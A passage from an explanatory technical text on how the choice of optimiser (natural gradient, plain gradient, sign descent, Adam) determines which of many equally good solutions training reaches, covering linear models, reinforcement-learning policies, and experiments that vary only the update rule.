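Kerekes and colleagues looked for tasks where this would hurt. In one, only 20 of 1,000 input features affected the label. With fewer examples than features, gradient descent on two- or three-layer diagonal networks reached up to 90% test accuracy, because depth pushed it toward sparse solutions. Natural gradient stayed at chance when it used the Fisher matrix computed from the training sample. It did better with an estimate of the population Fisher matrix, but still worse than gradient descent.

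In another task, the model had to fill in the missing entries of a rank-5 matrix. When the model represents the matrix as a product of other matrices, gradient descent changes the missing entries along with the observed ones, and the result tends to have low rank. Natural gradient updates each entry as if it were a separate weight, so the missing entries keep their starting values.

The results show that part of the useful bias people attribute to depth comes from depth combined with gradient descent, and that it can disappear under another update rule. The researchers chose these tasks because a preference for sparse or simple solutions was known to help with them, and they do not conclude that natural gradient generalises badly in general.

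### Preconditioning as a change of architecture

The dependence on how a model is written also works in reverse, since an engineer can imitate some changes of architecture by changing the optimiser. Suppose the network's weights w are a function of other weights φ, and gradient descent trains φ. If J is the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to φ, the chain rule gives, for tiny steps,

dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w)

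In terms of w, this is gradient descent with the preconditioner JJᵀ. For example, if w = φ² for each weight, then J has 2φ on its diagonal and JJᵀ has 4φ², which is 4w. The gradient on each weight is multiplied by the weight itself, so log w moves at a rate proportional to the gradient. This is mirror descent with the entropy potential, and the entropy rows of the table show the resulting solutions. When the weights start tiny, the solution is almost sparse, because w₂ has the larger gradient and its growth compounds, while w₁ barely grows. When they start larger, the effect disappears. Jacobs and colleagues describe a similar shift between an ℓ1 and a Euclidean bias for products of two weights, depending on the relative sizes of the two factors at the start.

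Pascanu and colleagues apply this idea to Power-propagation, an existing method for training sparse networks. It replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α > 1, so that weights near zero receive very small gradients and tend to stay there. Setting these small weights to zero after training reduces accuracy only slightly. Pascanu and colleagues propose keeping the original weights and instead multiplying each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, where β > 0. By the chain rule, β = 2 − 2/α matches Power-propagation up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

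They consider the optimiser the more natural place for this bias. Putting it there avoids computing the powers every time the network runs. It also avoids a conflict with Adam, which removes much of power-propagation's effect by scaling the small gradients back up. However, training is slower and β needs careful tuning, so a developer who chose this method would be deliberately accepting a slower optimiser to get a different kind of solution.

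Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that if a change of architecture can produce the same bias as a change of optimiser, one could argue for fixing the optimiser and putting every preference into the architecture. They reply that some biases are easier to express in the optimiser, and that someone adapting a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose how to train it. They call the correspondence between architecture and optimiser a "duality" only informally.

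Reparametrising the weights cannot turn gradient descent into sign descent or Muon. Both rules rescale the gradient by an amount that depends on the current gradient, whereas the rescaling that a reparametrisation produces, JJᵀ, depends only on the weights. In a diagonal network, if no weight in any layer exceeds 1 in absolute value, no product of them does either, so the largest ℓ∞ margin is the same at every depth. Jacobs and colleagues find that depth nevertheless changes how sign descent moves through such networks and how sparse the resulting solutions are. So even in a network this simple, the margin that the theorems attribute to sign descent does not fully describe what it learns.

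## Theorems on which optimal policy a learning agent reaches

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being given the correct answers. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, to raise the expected total reward. A reward k steps in the future usually counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

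Many tasks have more than one optimal policy. If two actions tie for best in some state, an agent earns the same reward on average whether it always takes the first, always takes the second, or chooses between them at random. The update rule can determine which of these policies training reaches, just as it can determine which perfect fit a linear model reaches.

### The policy gradient and Kakade's natural version

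The simplest case has a single state and a few actions, with a fixed reward r_a for each action a. A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number θ_a per action, its logit, and sets π_a = exp(θ_a)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. The expected reward is r̄ = Σ π_a r_a, and its derivative with respect to θ_a is

π_a (r_a − r̄)

The plain policy gradient method adds this gradient, multiplied by a small step size η, to the logits. Actions with above-average reward become more likely. Because the gradient for each action includes the factor π_a, the logit of a rarely chosen action changes slowly, however high its reward.

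In 2001 Sham Kakade applied Amari's natural gradient to policies by multiplying the policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For a softmax policy, the Fisher matrix is F = diag(π) − ππᵀ, and the policy gradient is exactly F times the list of rewards r. The two factors cancel, which leaves

θ_a ← θ_a + η r_a

(F has no inverse in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, but this shift does not change the policy.) The update no longer contains the factor π_a, so the logit of a rare action with a high reward rises as fast as that of a common action with the same reward.

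Trust-region methods derive from this rule. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises an estimate of the gain in reward while capping the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. When the cap is small, the solution is a natural gradient step whose length the cap determines. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the cap with an objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one round. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) calls natural policy gradient the prototype of both. But PPO usually optimises its objective with Adam, so a theorem about natural gradient does not automatically apply to it.

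### Three actions, two of them equally good

Suppose an agent has three actions with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and initially chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any policy that never takes the third action is optimal. Let u, v and w be the logits of the three actions.

Natural gradient raises u and v at the same rate and does not change w. The ratio of the first two probabilities is exp(u − v), so it stays at 5 to 3 while the third action's probability falls to zero, and training ends at (0.625, 0.375, 0).

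For the plain gradient, the average reward is 1 − π₃, so each good action beats the average by π₃. With tiny steps, u rises at the rate π₁π₃ and v at the rate π₂π₃. The first action starts out more likely, so its logit rises faster, which makes it more likely still. To find where this ends, look at exp(−u). Its rate of change is

−exp(−u) · π₁π₃ = −exp(−u) · (exp(u)/Z) · π₃ = −π₃/Z

The same calculation for exp(−v) gives −π₃/Z. The two quantities fall at the same rate, so exp(−u) − exp(−v) never changes. If the logits start at the logarithms of the probabilities, exp(−u) is initially 2 and exp(−v) is initially 3.33. Since exp(−u) cannot go below zero, exp(−v) cannot go below 1.33, and v can never rise above −0.29.

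The sum u + v + w is also constant, because the three derivatives π_a(r_a − r̄) add up to r̄ − r̄ = 0. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) proves the same for tasks with many steps. If u and v both stayed bounded, w would too, and the third action would keep some probability and continue to increase u and v. So at least one of them must grow without limit, and since it cannot be v, it is u, and training ends at (1, 0, 0).

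The two agents have the same task, starting policy and final reward, but one mixes two actions and the other commits to one. Both update rules are steepest ascent, and they differ in whether distance is measured between policies or between logits.

The difference is already visible when the two agents earn the same reward partway through training. The table gives the probabilities of the first two actions.

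| Expected reward | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (start) | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.500, 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.619, 0.371 | 0.782, 0.208 |
| 0.9999 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.965, 0.035 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.625, 0.375 | 1, 0 |

Much of the plain agent's commitment comes after its reward has almost stopped rising. It takes about 84 times as long to reach a reward of 0.9999 as to reach 0.99, while for natural gradient the same ratio is 2.4. A developer who stops training at 99% of the possible reward would see only part of the effect.

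The exp(−u) argument holds only for tiny steps, but the tendency also occurs with larger ones. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, show that every step of the exact plain gradient increases the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions, and they call the method "self-reinforcing". The exception is an agent that starts with exactly equal probabilities for the tied actions. For example, an agent that starts at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0). *Small steps no more* (2025) notes that starting points leading to a mixture have measure zero, so a random start would almost never land on one.

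### The nearest optimal policy

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved a general version of the natural gradient result. It covers any task with finitely many states and actions, as long as the agent has some chance of visiting every state. They measure how far a policy π is from the starting policy π₀ by the Kakade divergence,

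D(π, π₀) = Σ d_π(s) · KL(π(·|s), π₀(·|s))

The sum runs over states, and d_π(s) is the discounted share of time that an agent following π spends in state s. With exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, natural policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the initial policy. Müller and Cayci call this the generalised maximum-entropy optimal policy, because if the agent starts with all actions equally likely, a small divergence means high entropy, or randomness.

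The proof describes a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. In those terms the expected reward is a linear function on a flat-sided region, and natural gradient becomes a relative of mirror descent. It follows that the policy at training time t is exactly the one that maximises

R(π) − D(π, π₀)/t

where R(π) is the expected reward. Natural gradient therefore behaves as if the reward included a penalty for leaving the starting policy, one that fades as training goes on. No optimal policy earns less than the current one, so if one of them were also closer to the start, it would score higher on this formula. The current policy is thus never further from the start than the nearest optimal policy, and in the limit it becomes that policy.

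With one state, the nearest optimal policy keeps the starting ratios among the best actions, as in the example, but with several states it may not. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, each leading to a room with three buttons, and the episode ends after it presses one. In room A two buttons give a reward of 1, in room B only one does, and the rest give 0. An agent that has learned to press a rewarded button in each room gets the same reward through either door.

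The agent starts with every choice equally likely. Restricting it to two of the three buttons adds log(3/2) to the divergence in room A, and restricting it to one adds log 3 in room B. The total divergence is smallest when the agent chooses door A with odds of 2^γ to 1, which is 65% of the time when γ is 0.9. It comes to prefer door A because room A gives reward more often while the agent is still pressing buttons almost at random. Once the agent has learned both rooms, this preference stops growing but remains.

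More than one geometry is called "natural". *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) compares Kakade's rule with a later one by Morimura and colleagues, which measures distance between the joint frequencies of states and actions. In the two-door example, applying the same nearest-point argument to Morimura's rule gives odds of 2^(γ/(1+γ)) to 1 for door A, so the agent chooses it only 58% of the time.

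Müller and Cayci extend the theorem to other strictly convex potentials, each with its own divergence, provided the training path never reaches the boundary of the set of policies. The table shows the policy that each of several update rules reaches on the three-action problem.

| Geometry | Constant during training | End point |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (natural gradient) | π₁/π₂ | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
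| Tsallis entropy with exponent ½ | 1/√π₂ − 1/√π₁ | (0.638, 0.362, 0) |
| Euclidean distance between probabilities | π₁ − π₂ | (0.600, 0.400, 0) |
| Euclidean distance between logits (plain gradient) | exp(−u) − exp(−v) | (1, 0, 0) |

The theorem covers the first two rows. The Euclidean rule on probabilities reaches the boundary, but a direct calculation gives its end point. The results in the first three rows are close together. The plain gradient's result differs because it updates logits, so, as with linear models, how the policy is parameterised matters as much as the choice of Euclidean distance.

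### A reward that settles and a policy that does not

With finite steps, the reward can approach its maximum while the policy keeps moving among optimal policies and never converges. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, ruled this out for a large family of rules with exact values and any constant step size. The potential must be a sum of identical terms, one per action, which covers the first three rows of the table. They show that the policy converges to some optimal policy, but not which one. In the three-action problem, the step size doesn't change which policy natural gradient reaches, because natural gradient keeps the ratio exactly at any step size. In tasks with several states, the step size could still affect which policy a rule reaches.

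The condition on the potential matters. Three months later, with help from the language model GPT-5.6, the same two researchers published a potential that does not split into separate terms in *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* (2026). The rewards are again (1, 1, 0), and the starting probabilities are almost exactly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reward converges to 1, but the probability of the first action swings between about 0.38 and 0.62 for ever. The swings are evenly spaced in the logarithm of training time, so each takes about 535 times as long as the one before.

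This potential is impractical because it contains the sine of a logarithm of a logarithm, but it shows that an agent's behaviour can keep changing while its reward curve is flat.

### Sampled rewards and premature commitment

The results above assume that the agent knows every action's reward. A real agent tries one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. The standard correction divides the observed reward by the probability of the action, which gives an estimate of each action's reward that is correct on average. Sampled natural gradient therefore adds η r_a/π_a to the logit of the action the agent tried and nothing to the others. If all rewards are positive, trying any action makes the agent more likely to try it again, even when a better one exists.

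Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this loop can trap an agent permanently. They gave it two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and subtracted a baseline from each reward before the update. A baseline is a fixed number, normally used to reduce noise, that doesn't change the average update. With a baseline of −1, the agent learns as if the rewards were 2 and 1, so choosing the worse action also reinforces it. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse action, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each size.

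They also proved a lower bound on the probability that the agent takes the worse action forever. The bound is 55% for an agent that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better action and uses a step size of 1.

The plain gradient avoids this problem. Suppose an agent happens to choose the same action at every step. Under sampled natural gradient, the probability of choosing a different action shrinks exponentially, so its sum over all future steps is finite and the agent may never try another action. Under the plain gradient, the factor π_a(r_a − r̄) slows the shift towards the repeated action, and the probability of choosing a different one shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. *Small steps no more* proves that the sampled plain gradient converges to the best action at any constant learning rate, if no two actions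 have the same average reward.

The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues shows that this trade-off is general. With exact gradients, the plain method's shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/t, while natural gradient's shrinks exponentially. With sampled gradients, any method without outside information about which actions are best either converges no faster than 1/t or has some probability of never reaching the optimum. The proofs assume noiseless rewards.

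The choice of baseline can remove the problem. Chung and colleagues ran sampled natural gradient on three actions with rewards (1, 0.7, 0), starting from a policy that took the best action less than 1% of the time. With the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, some of the 15 runs ended on the second-best action. With the current expected reward as the baseline, all 15 reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural gradient converges to an optimal policy with the expected-reward baseline. The failures therefore depend on geometry, sampling and baseline together, so a comparison of update rules has to keep the baseline fixed.

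Sampling also changes what happens between tied actions. With rewards (1, 1, 0) and no baseline, at every step of sampled natural gradient there is at least a fixed positive chance that the agent will try only the more likely of the two good actions from then on. Such a run is therefore certain to begin eventually. The agent commits to one of the good actions, with luck determining which, instead of reaching the mixture (0.625, 0.375, 0).

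With the plain gradient, by contrast, a policy that has only the two tied actions left never settles on either. The agent tries the first with probability π₁, which raises u − v by 2ηπ₂, and the second with probability π₂, which lowers u − v by 2ηπ₁. The average change is zero, as in a fair bet, and a standard theorem about such bets with limited stakes implies that u − v eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The policy therefore alternates between long periods near one action and long periods near the other.

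So without a baseline, sampling roughly reverses the result for exact gradients. If the baseline is the expected reward, the updates to the two good actions shrink as the third action's probability approaches zero, and natural gradient can again converge to a mixture. For the plain gradient with ties, the argument by Mei, Zhong and colleagues covers only the average update, and *Small steps no more* lists the sampled case as an open question.

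Two runs of sampled natural gradient that differ only in their random seed can end on different actions, a larger difference than the one between most rows of the table. To test for an effect of the optimiser, an experimenter would therefore have to compare the distribution of final policies over many seeds.

### Function approximation

The theorems so far assume that each state has its own logits. A neural network shares its weights across states, which limits the policies it can represent and makes a change in one state affect others. This can leave only one optimal policy for training to reach. If a model can only produce logits of the form (2θ, θ, 0), it approaches full reward on the three-action problem only as θ grows without limit, so natural and plain gradient both end at (1, 0, 0).

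Sharing can also change the natural gradient update. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) points out that the update may need to be modified, and may take a different form, when the policy must stay within a restricted class.

An earlier result allows for sampling and linear function approximation. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied an agent with two parts: a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and an actor, which adds those estimates to the policy's logits. When each state has its own logits, this update is natural policy gradient. Their version instead computes the logits as linear functions of the state's features, and it learns from a single run without resets or any added incentive to explore.

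They proved that, with high probability, the policy stays within a certain KL divergence of the optimal policy that chooses uniformly among the best actions in each state. In the example with two doors, that optimal policy would choose each door half the time, unlike the one selected in Müller and Cayci's theorem. The limit on the divergence is ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions, and it does not grow with the length of training. The agent therefore never abandons a good action completely and needs no separate mechanism for exploration.

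However, the bound constrains behaviour only very weakly. With three actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101, which would allow the probability of one of two equally good actions to fall to roughly 10⁻⁸⁸. The theorem rules out permanent lock-in, but an observer could not distinguish such a policy from one fully committed to the other action. The result supports the direction of Müller and Cayci's finding but does not identify the policy that training reaches.

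### Explicit entropy and KL terms

Many developers add a term to the reward that favours randomness or penalises distance from a reference policy, which is also common in reinforcement learning for language models. Müller and Cayci show that maximising R(π) − τD(π, π_ref) has a single solution for any strength τ above zero, so every update rule that converges to the optimum reaches the same policy.

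With one state, that policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ). In the three-action example with τ = 0.1, this multiplies the probability of each good action, relative to the third, by about 22,000. If the reference is the starting policy, the optimum is (0.625, 0.375, 0.00001), so the plain gradient now ends with nearly the same mixture as natural gradient. An entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a uniform reference, gives about (0.5, 0.5, 0.00002) under either rule.

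Even a weak term is enough to determine which of the tied policies the agent reaches, because they all earn the same reward. A very weak term may take longer to have this effect than the training run lasts, and until then the geometry still matters. An experimenter testing whether the update rule affects the final policy should therefore set such terms to zero or vary them deliberately.

### Why this is not yet a difference of goal

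The difference between the mixing agent and the committed agent can matter if rewards change. Suppose the first action stops giving reward after both agents have reached a reward of 0.9999, and both then continue with the plain gradient. The committed agent takes about three times as long as the mixing agent to move 90% of its probability to the second action. It is less adaptable, but both agents are still being trained towards the same objective, and neither was giving up any reward before the change.

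Their choices in training also don't show that they have different goals. Suppose the first action collects a coin and the second a gem, each worth 1. An agent that always takes the coin might be pursuing coins, or it might be pursuing reward and taking the coin out of habit. Offering it a worthless coin and a valuable gem in a new setting could distinguish these explanations, but the theorems about separate logits can't be used to predict its choice there, because the logits for a state the agent has never visited keep their starting values.

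The agent's 65% preference for door A is left over from the period when it was still making mistakes. Its reward does not favour having more options, though an observer might conclude from the policy that the agent values them. Such a preference could become a goal-like pattern only if the agent carried it into new situations. That depends on how a network generalises, which the theorems about finite tables of states do not cover.

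## Experiments that change only the update rule

The theorems about linear models and small decision problems predict that an update rule can determine which of many solutions training finds. Experimenters test this on neural networks by changing only the update rule and comparing the results. In an early test, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019, *Identity Crisis*) trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to reproduce a single picture of a handwritten 7. A network can do this perfectly by copying any input, by always outputting that 7, or in many other ways. Networks trained with SGD, Adam and three related optimisers all reproduced the 7 but gave very different outputs for new pictures.

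Changing only the update rule is difficult, because different optimisers need different settings to work well and several other choices also affect which solution training reaches.

### What a fair comparison controls

The first such choice is the initial weights. Zhang and colleagues also varied only the formula for drawing these weights at random, and this too strongly affected the outputs for new pictures. If two optimisers start from different weights, a difference caused by those weights may look like an effect of geometry. The optimisers need to start from the same weights, even if different weights would compute the same function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that no standard optimiser trains a transformer equivalently after its weights are rewritten without changing its function.

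The order of the data also matters. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much a standard quality score for image generators varies between training runs. Changing only the data order produced about 51% of the spread that came from changing the whole random seed. Two optimisers that see the same batches in different orders would therefore differ somewhat even if geometry had no effect.

Comparing optimisers at the same learning rate is unfair because they can work best at very different rates. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026), the best rates for different optimisers differed by a median factor of about 30 to 1,300, depending on the task. Tuning each optimiser separately changed the ranking in nearly all of the 19 settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning the learning rate alone made a widely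 used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter language model. A new optimiser that seemed twice as fast as the original recipe might therefore have had no advantage over well-tuned AdamW.

Weight decay is harder to control. Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser based on sign descent, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Under a sign-based rule with weight decay λ, each step adds at most η to a weight's size while the decay removes ηλ|w|, so in the long run no weight can exceed 1/λ. A decay of 0.1 allows weights of up to 10, and a decay of 0.6 only up to 1.7. An experimenter has to try both shared and separately tuned values, because a shared value leaves one optimiser far from its best setting, while separate values can let the two reach different sets of solutions, whatever their geometry.

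The ranking of optimisers can change with batch size, even after careful tuning. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at every batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch but came third at 2 million, where Shampoo was best. Researchers who test only one batch size could therefore mistake an optimiser's response to noisy gradients for a general advantage of its geometry.

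The stopping point can also change how optimisers rank. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a comparison at an earlier checkpoint can give the opposite of the final ranking.

Finally, runs of the same optimiser vary with the random seed. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model three times with each of four optimisers. The mean loss was 3.350 with AdamW and 3.300 with NorMuon, a variant of Muon. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006, too small to explain the gap. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), by contrast, the variation between seeds was about as large as several of the gaps between optimisers, so the paper compares each optimiser with AdamW on the same seed before averaging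 the differences.

Most of these examples concern the loss, but the same factors can change a model's predictions at equal loss.

### A task with thousands of perfect answers

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, used a stricter control than fair tuning by building preconditioners that differ only in their directions. They studied abductive learning, in which a network predicts hidden labels, logical rules correct the predictions, and the network trains on the corrected labels.

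In the main task, the network sees photographs of cats and birds, grouped into bags of four, and the only supervision is the number of cats in each bag. A bag with one cat has four possible labellings, a bag with two has six, and a bag with three has four. Six bags with 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 cats therefore have (4 × 6 × 4)² = 9,216 labellings that fit the counts, and only one is correct.

Suppose a smaller bag holds two photographs, one of a cat and one of a bird, and the network gives the first a 60% chance of being the cat and the second a 40% chance. The labelling "cat, bird" then has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and "bird, cat" has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Their sum, 0.52, is the probability that the network's labels satisfy the count, which Gao and Jiang call the legal evidence. Dividing each labelling's probability by this sum gives new targets of 69% and 31%, and the network takes one gradient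 step towards them. The step raises the probability of the labelling the network already rated more likely, whether or not it is correct. Repeating such steps minimises −log(legal evidence), and any labelling that fits the counts can bring this loss to zero.

In most of the experiments only a final linear layer learned, with weights w, on features from a fixed pretrained network. If X is the matrix whose rows are the features of the training images, the images' scores are Xw, and a higher score means a higher probability of "cat". Let R list the correction for each image, which is its target minus the current prediction. Gradient descent changes w in the direction XᵀR, and with a preconditioner M the direction is MXᵀR. Up to a constant factor, the scores therefore change by

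ηXMXᵀR = ηKR

Each entry of the Gram matrix K = XMXᵀ measures how much correcting the score of one image also changes the score of another. The preconditioner M therefore determines which images' scores change together during training.

### Same eigenvalues, different labels

Gao and Jiang give a two-label example that can be checked by hand. Suppose the supervision fixes image 2 as a cat and leaves image 1 open. The target for image 1 always equals its prediction, so its correction is zero. Let K have 1 on the diagonal and c elsewhere, with c between 0 and 1. Each step raises the score of image 2 by some amount d and the score of image 1 by cd. Both scores grow without limit, so the model ends up classifying image 1 as a cat from any starting point. If the off-diagonal entries are −c instead, each step lowers the score of image 1 by cd, and the model ends up classifying it as a bird.

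An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Both versions of K have the same eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the same eigenvalues, 1 + c and 1 − c, but the second version swaps which eigenvalue belongs to which eigenvector. Learning is fastest with the first K when both scores rise together, and with the second when they move apart.

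The score of image 2 follows the same path in both runs, and the loss depends only on that score, so the two runs have identical loss curves. A difference in speed therefore cannot explain why they give image 1 opposite labels.

In this example, nothing in the data keeps image 1 at either label. The main theorem covers a harder case, in which every labelling attracts nearby runs. Gao and Jiang prove that a labelling does this exactly when every other permitted labelling differs from it on at least two images. They then construct tasks with any chosen number of such labellings (at least three) and one Gram matrix for each labelling. The matrices have the same eigenvalues and use the same step size, but from the same start each leads to a different labelling. Small changes to the start or the matrices do not change the outcome.

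The smallest case has four images in two pairs. The permitted labellings are four cats, birds in the first pair only, and birds in the second pair only. The network initially gives each image a 31% chance of being a cat. This makes four birds the most likely labelling, but the rules forbid it, so the target chance of being a cat is higher for every image, at 55%.

Each matrix has one slow direction, with eigenvalue 1/6, and three fast ones, with eigenvalue 1. If the slow direction is the difference between the two pairs, the cat probabilities of both pairs rise together and the network ends up labelling all four images as cats. If the slow direction is the first pair, the second pair's cat probabilities pass 50% while the first pair's have hardly moved. Labelling the first pair as birds now fits the rules. Once the second pair's probabilities are close to 100%, an image in the first pair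 still at 32% has a target of only 18%, so later steps lower its probability and the network ends up labelling the first pair as birds. If the slow direction is the second pair, the network ends up with the third labelling.

If one preconditioner were twice another, training with tiny steps would follow the same path at twice the speed. Matching all the eigenvalues rules this out, along with any other difference in the overall set of speeds. The preconditioners then differ only in which combinations of labels are learned quickly. Relative speed is still part of the mechanism, since the first pair ends up wrong because it was learned slowly. The theorem shows that the order of learning can permanently determine the answer, even when every run eventually fits the data perfectly.

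Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem implied that preconditioners with equal eigenvalues can lead to different solutions in linear regression. The new result extends this to discrete labels and to a loss whose targets depend on the network's own predictions.

### Ninety-six runs on 24 photographs

Gao and Jiang tested the theorem on six sets of 24 photographs, with four random starts for each set. From each start, they trained the final layer once with each of four preconditioners whose Gram matrices had the same eigenvalues. Two of these matrices used directions computed from the image features, one reversing the other's order of fast and slow directions. The other two used random directions. This gave 96 runs in 24 matched groups. Every step used all the photographs, so the runs could not differ in data order.

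All 96 runs satisfied every count with high confidence. In each of the 24 groups, the four preconditioners led to four different labellings. Two runs from the same group differed on a median of 10 of the 24 training labels. Their accuracy on 2,000 new photographs differed by a median of 11.2 percentage points, and their accuracy on 500 new counting questions by 5.0 points. Only the preconditioner varied within a group, so it must have caused these differences.

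Comparing these figures with chance shows how arbitrary the labellings were. Two labellings drawn at random from the 9,216 would differ on 10 images on average, and a random labelling would be correct on about 14 of the 24 images, or 58%. The median accuracy on the training images was 58% for three of the preconditioners and 50% for the fourth. The runs had learned to satisfy the counts but little about cats and birds. Their mean accuracy on new photographs was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

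Gao and Jiang also ran ordinary gradient descent for reference. After the same 8,000 steps, its networks labelled a median of 85% of the training images correctly, but none of the 24 runs met the standard for a confident fit. Under gradient descent, the network's outputs for images with similar features move together, which helps if similar images tend to have the same label. The designed preconditioners weaken or scramble this link between similar images. The experiment therefore shows that geometry can determine which perfect fit a network reaches, but the 11.2 points are not an estimate of how much two standard optimisers would differ.

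### When a labelling becomes final

The bag with two photographs and one cat also shows why an early choice can become permanent. For the two labels to swap, one prediction has to pass through 50%. If the other prediction is q at that moment, the legal evidence is 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.5, whatever q is. If the training steps are small enough, each one raises the legal evidence, so once it is above 0.5 the labels can no longer swap.

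Gao and Jiang prove this for any task in which any two permitted labellings differ on at least two images. After the evidence passes one half, changing the preconditioner, even at every step, cannot alter a label. No lower threshold would give the same guarantee. The theorem requires fixed features, full batches, small steps and limits on how strongly the preconditioner stretches or shrinks any direction.

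They checked this on the 96 runs. When a run first passed one half, they continued it in three ways for 4,000 steps each. One continuation switched to a preconditioner that had led to a different labelling from the same start. The other two used preconditioners designed to slow the least certain label. None of the 288 continuations changed any label, and 93 of the 96 labellings contained errors. The theorem guarantees this outcome, so the experiment mainly confirms that the calculations met the theorem's conditions.

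The runs passed one half after a median of 65% of the steps they needed for a confident fit, so the labels became final well before training was complete. Gao and Jiang also searched backwards through each run for earlier moments at which another preconditioner could still have changed a label. In all 96 runs, they found such moments after the last label change visible in the run itself, so labels that have stopped changing are not necessarily final.

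Changing the loss can succeed where changing the preconditioner fails. In a further task, only the true labels fit all the counts. Each of 256 photographs appeared in one same-class pair, whose count reveals both labels, and in eight mixed pairs. Gradient descent was run from 32 random starts on each of three image sets, with the mixed pairs carrying 98% of the weight in the loss. Of the 96 runs, 71 learned every label and 25 got every label wrong. The proportions were nearly the same for SGD with small batches. Two runs picked at random would have opposite results 39% of the time, so comparing optimisers from different starts could easily be misleading.

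The 25 failed runs were approaching a local minimum of the loss, which no preconditioner can remove. Gao and Jiang instead lowered the weight of the mixed pairs to 80% and later restored it. All 25 runs recovered every label and kept them, whereas continued training with the original loss recovered none.

### Traces of earlier training in ordinary networks

Early differences can also persist in networks that do not meet the conditions of the lock-in theorem. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks with SGD to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on identical batches of all ten digits.

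In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on 3.1% of the test images. In five pairs that continued for 50,000 shared updates, the disagreement was 2.9% at the end, and the differences in internal representation had not shrunk. Each of these networks misclassified about 1.6% of the test images, so with 2.9% disagreement, the two networks in a pair made almost none of the same mistakes.

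Much of the internal difference between the two networks had no practical effect. When Mutlu trained new output layers on their frozen representations with 500 examples per digit, the accuracies were nearly equal. Replacing ReLU with a variant that passes on a small signal for negative inputs reduced the final disagreement from 2.6% to 1.4%, which suggests that how much disagreement persists also depends on the architecture, but this comparison used only five pairs.

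Because everything else was identical, the order of the early tasks must have caused these differences. This shows that long shared training does not always erase an early difference, and a different optimiser could equally produce such a difference. The design does not show whether task order matters more than a small random change at the same stage would.

### SGD against Adam on whole networks

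In their final comparison of optimisers, Gao and Jiang trained all the layers of a network with standard rules. They used sets of 1,024 cat and bird photographs, divided into 256 bags, and again gave the network only the counts. They prepared 32 initial networks, each a pretrained image network with a new random final layer, and trained each one once with SGD and once with Adam on the same sequence of batches.

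Adam satisfied every count in all 32 runs, and SGD did so in 28. In all 28 comparable pairs, the two optimisers reached different labellings. They disagreed on a median of 90 of the 1,024 training labels, and their accuracy on new photographs differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points.

The learning rates account for much of this. Gao and Jiang first chose them in the usual way, by the lowest loss on a separate set of images. With those rates, the median disagreement was 30 labels and the median gap in accuracy was 0.35 points. They then used the true labels of the separate set to find which direction of change in the rates produced more labelling errors, and chose new rates in that direction that still satisfied the counts. These new rates produced the figures of 90 labels and 4.1 points. The optimisers differed under both settings, but the second set of rates tripled the number of differing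 labels and made the accuracy gap more than ten times as large.

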